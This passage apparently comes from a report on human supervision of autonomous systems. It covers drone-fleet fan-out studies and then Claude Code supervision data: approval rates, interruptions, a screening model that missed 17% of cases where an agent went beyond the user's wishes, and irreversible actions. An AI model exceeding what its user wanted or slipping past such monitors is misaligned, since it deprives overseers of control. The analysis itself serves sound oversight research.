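As the fleet grew, pilots kept a fair idea of the mission but lost track of which drones were in trouble. Most of that loss came when the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones. Output per drone hardly changed over that range, so a company that measured only output would have missed the problem. The lower output per drone with 15 drones is weaker evidence of overload than it seems. There were only 532 points to inspect, so 15 drones could inspect an average of at most 35.5 each, fewer than drones in the smaller fleets did, however well the pilots managed them.

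The study also calculated a fan-out of 10.6. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and an average interaction took about 25. The 263 seconds run from one interaction to the next, so the fan-out formula doesn't need to add 1. Taking over a drone took longer than the average interaction. Flying one by hand took about 38 seconds, including 5 to grasp the situation. With 5 drones, a new request comes about every 53 seconds, so the pilot can usually finish before the next one. With 15, a request comes about every 18 seconds, so about two other drones will need attention before the pilot is done.

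Pilots adapted to larger numbers of drones by intervening less. One pilot replanned routes to finish the smaller buildings first when he had few drones, but when he had many, he concentrated on keeping them safe and left the rest to the autopilot. Another would be comfortable with five drones in real life and would use 15 only in a simulator. Tests of six pilots in seven-minute sessions can't establish how many drones one person can supervise, and real radio links would probably lower the number.

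Software could help by choosing which machine the supervisor attends to first. Nguyen and colleagues describe Fleet-DAgger, a method that sends the supervisor to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face a high risk. It assumes that a person can switch between robots instantly, which the drone pilots could not. In another study they cite, software used eye tracking and task behaviour to classify the situation awareness of an operator of two simulated robots as high or low, with 74% accuracy. That might be accurate enough to prompt a further check, but it is hardly enough to decide who should be in control.

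### Supervising software agents

People now also supervise software agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Many agents wait for the user's approval before each action, which is Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users can instead let the agent proceed and stop it if they see something wrong, which is closer to Level 6.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published data in February 2026 on how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

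Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. The data fit that interpretation, which is more reassuring than if people had stopped watching. But more interruptions don't prove closer attention, because someone who approves every action can refuse the next one and so has less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave, and they probably give the agent harder work. The data don't show how many mistakes either group missed.

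Requiring a person to approve every action doesn't guarantee attention either. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but someone who almost always clicks "yes" can easily stop reading them, like Bainbridge's operators with their logs. Anthropic responded by having another model screen the actions. In Anthropic's tests, that model missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

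Fan-out also applies to agents, and it depends heavily on the work they do. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. If checking the result takes a minute, one person can barely keep two agents busy. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. With 45-minute turns and five-minute checks, the formula gives ten agents. But five minutes may not be enough to understand 45 minutes of an agent's programming, and a person who rushes the check will find the errors later, when they are harder to undo. If a shared service fails and all ten agents stop at once, they will queue for attention as the robotaxis did.

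Software agents differ from vehicles most in how urgently they need a person's response. A stopped vehicle can block an ambulance, but an agent that stops to ask a question can usually wait until the user is free to answer. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Unlike a collision, changes to a programmer's files can also be reversed by restoring an earlier version.

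Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a database, are an exception. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface. A veto is worth little for these actions, because an agent can finish one before anyone has read what it is about to do. It makes more sense to require consent for them and let the agent get on with the rest, so that the user still has a reason to read each request. That depends on the agent recognizing which actions are irreversible, and computers can misclassify things, as the Patriot air defense system did when it identified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.
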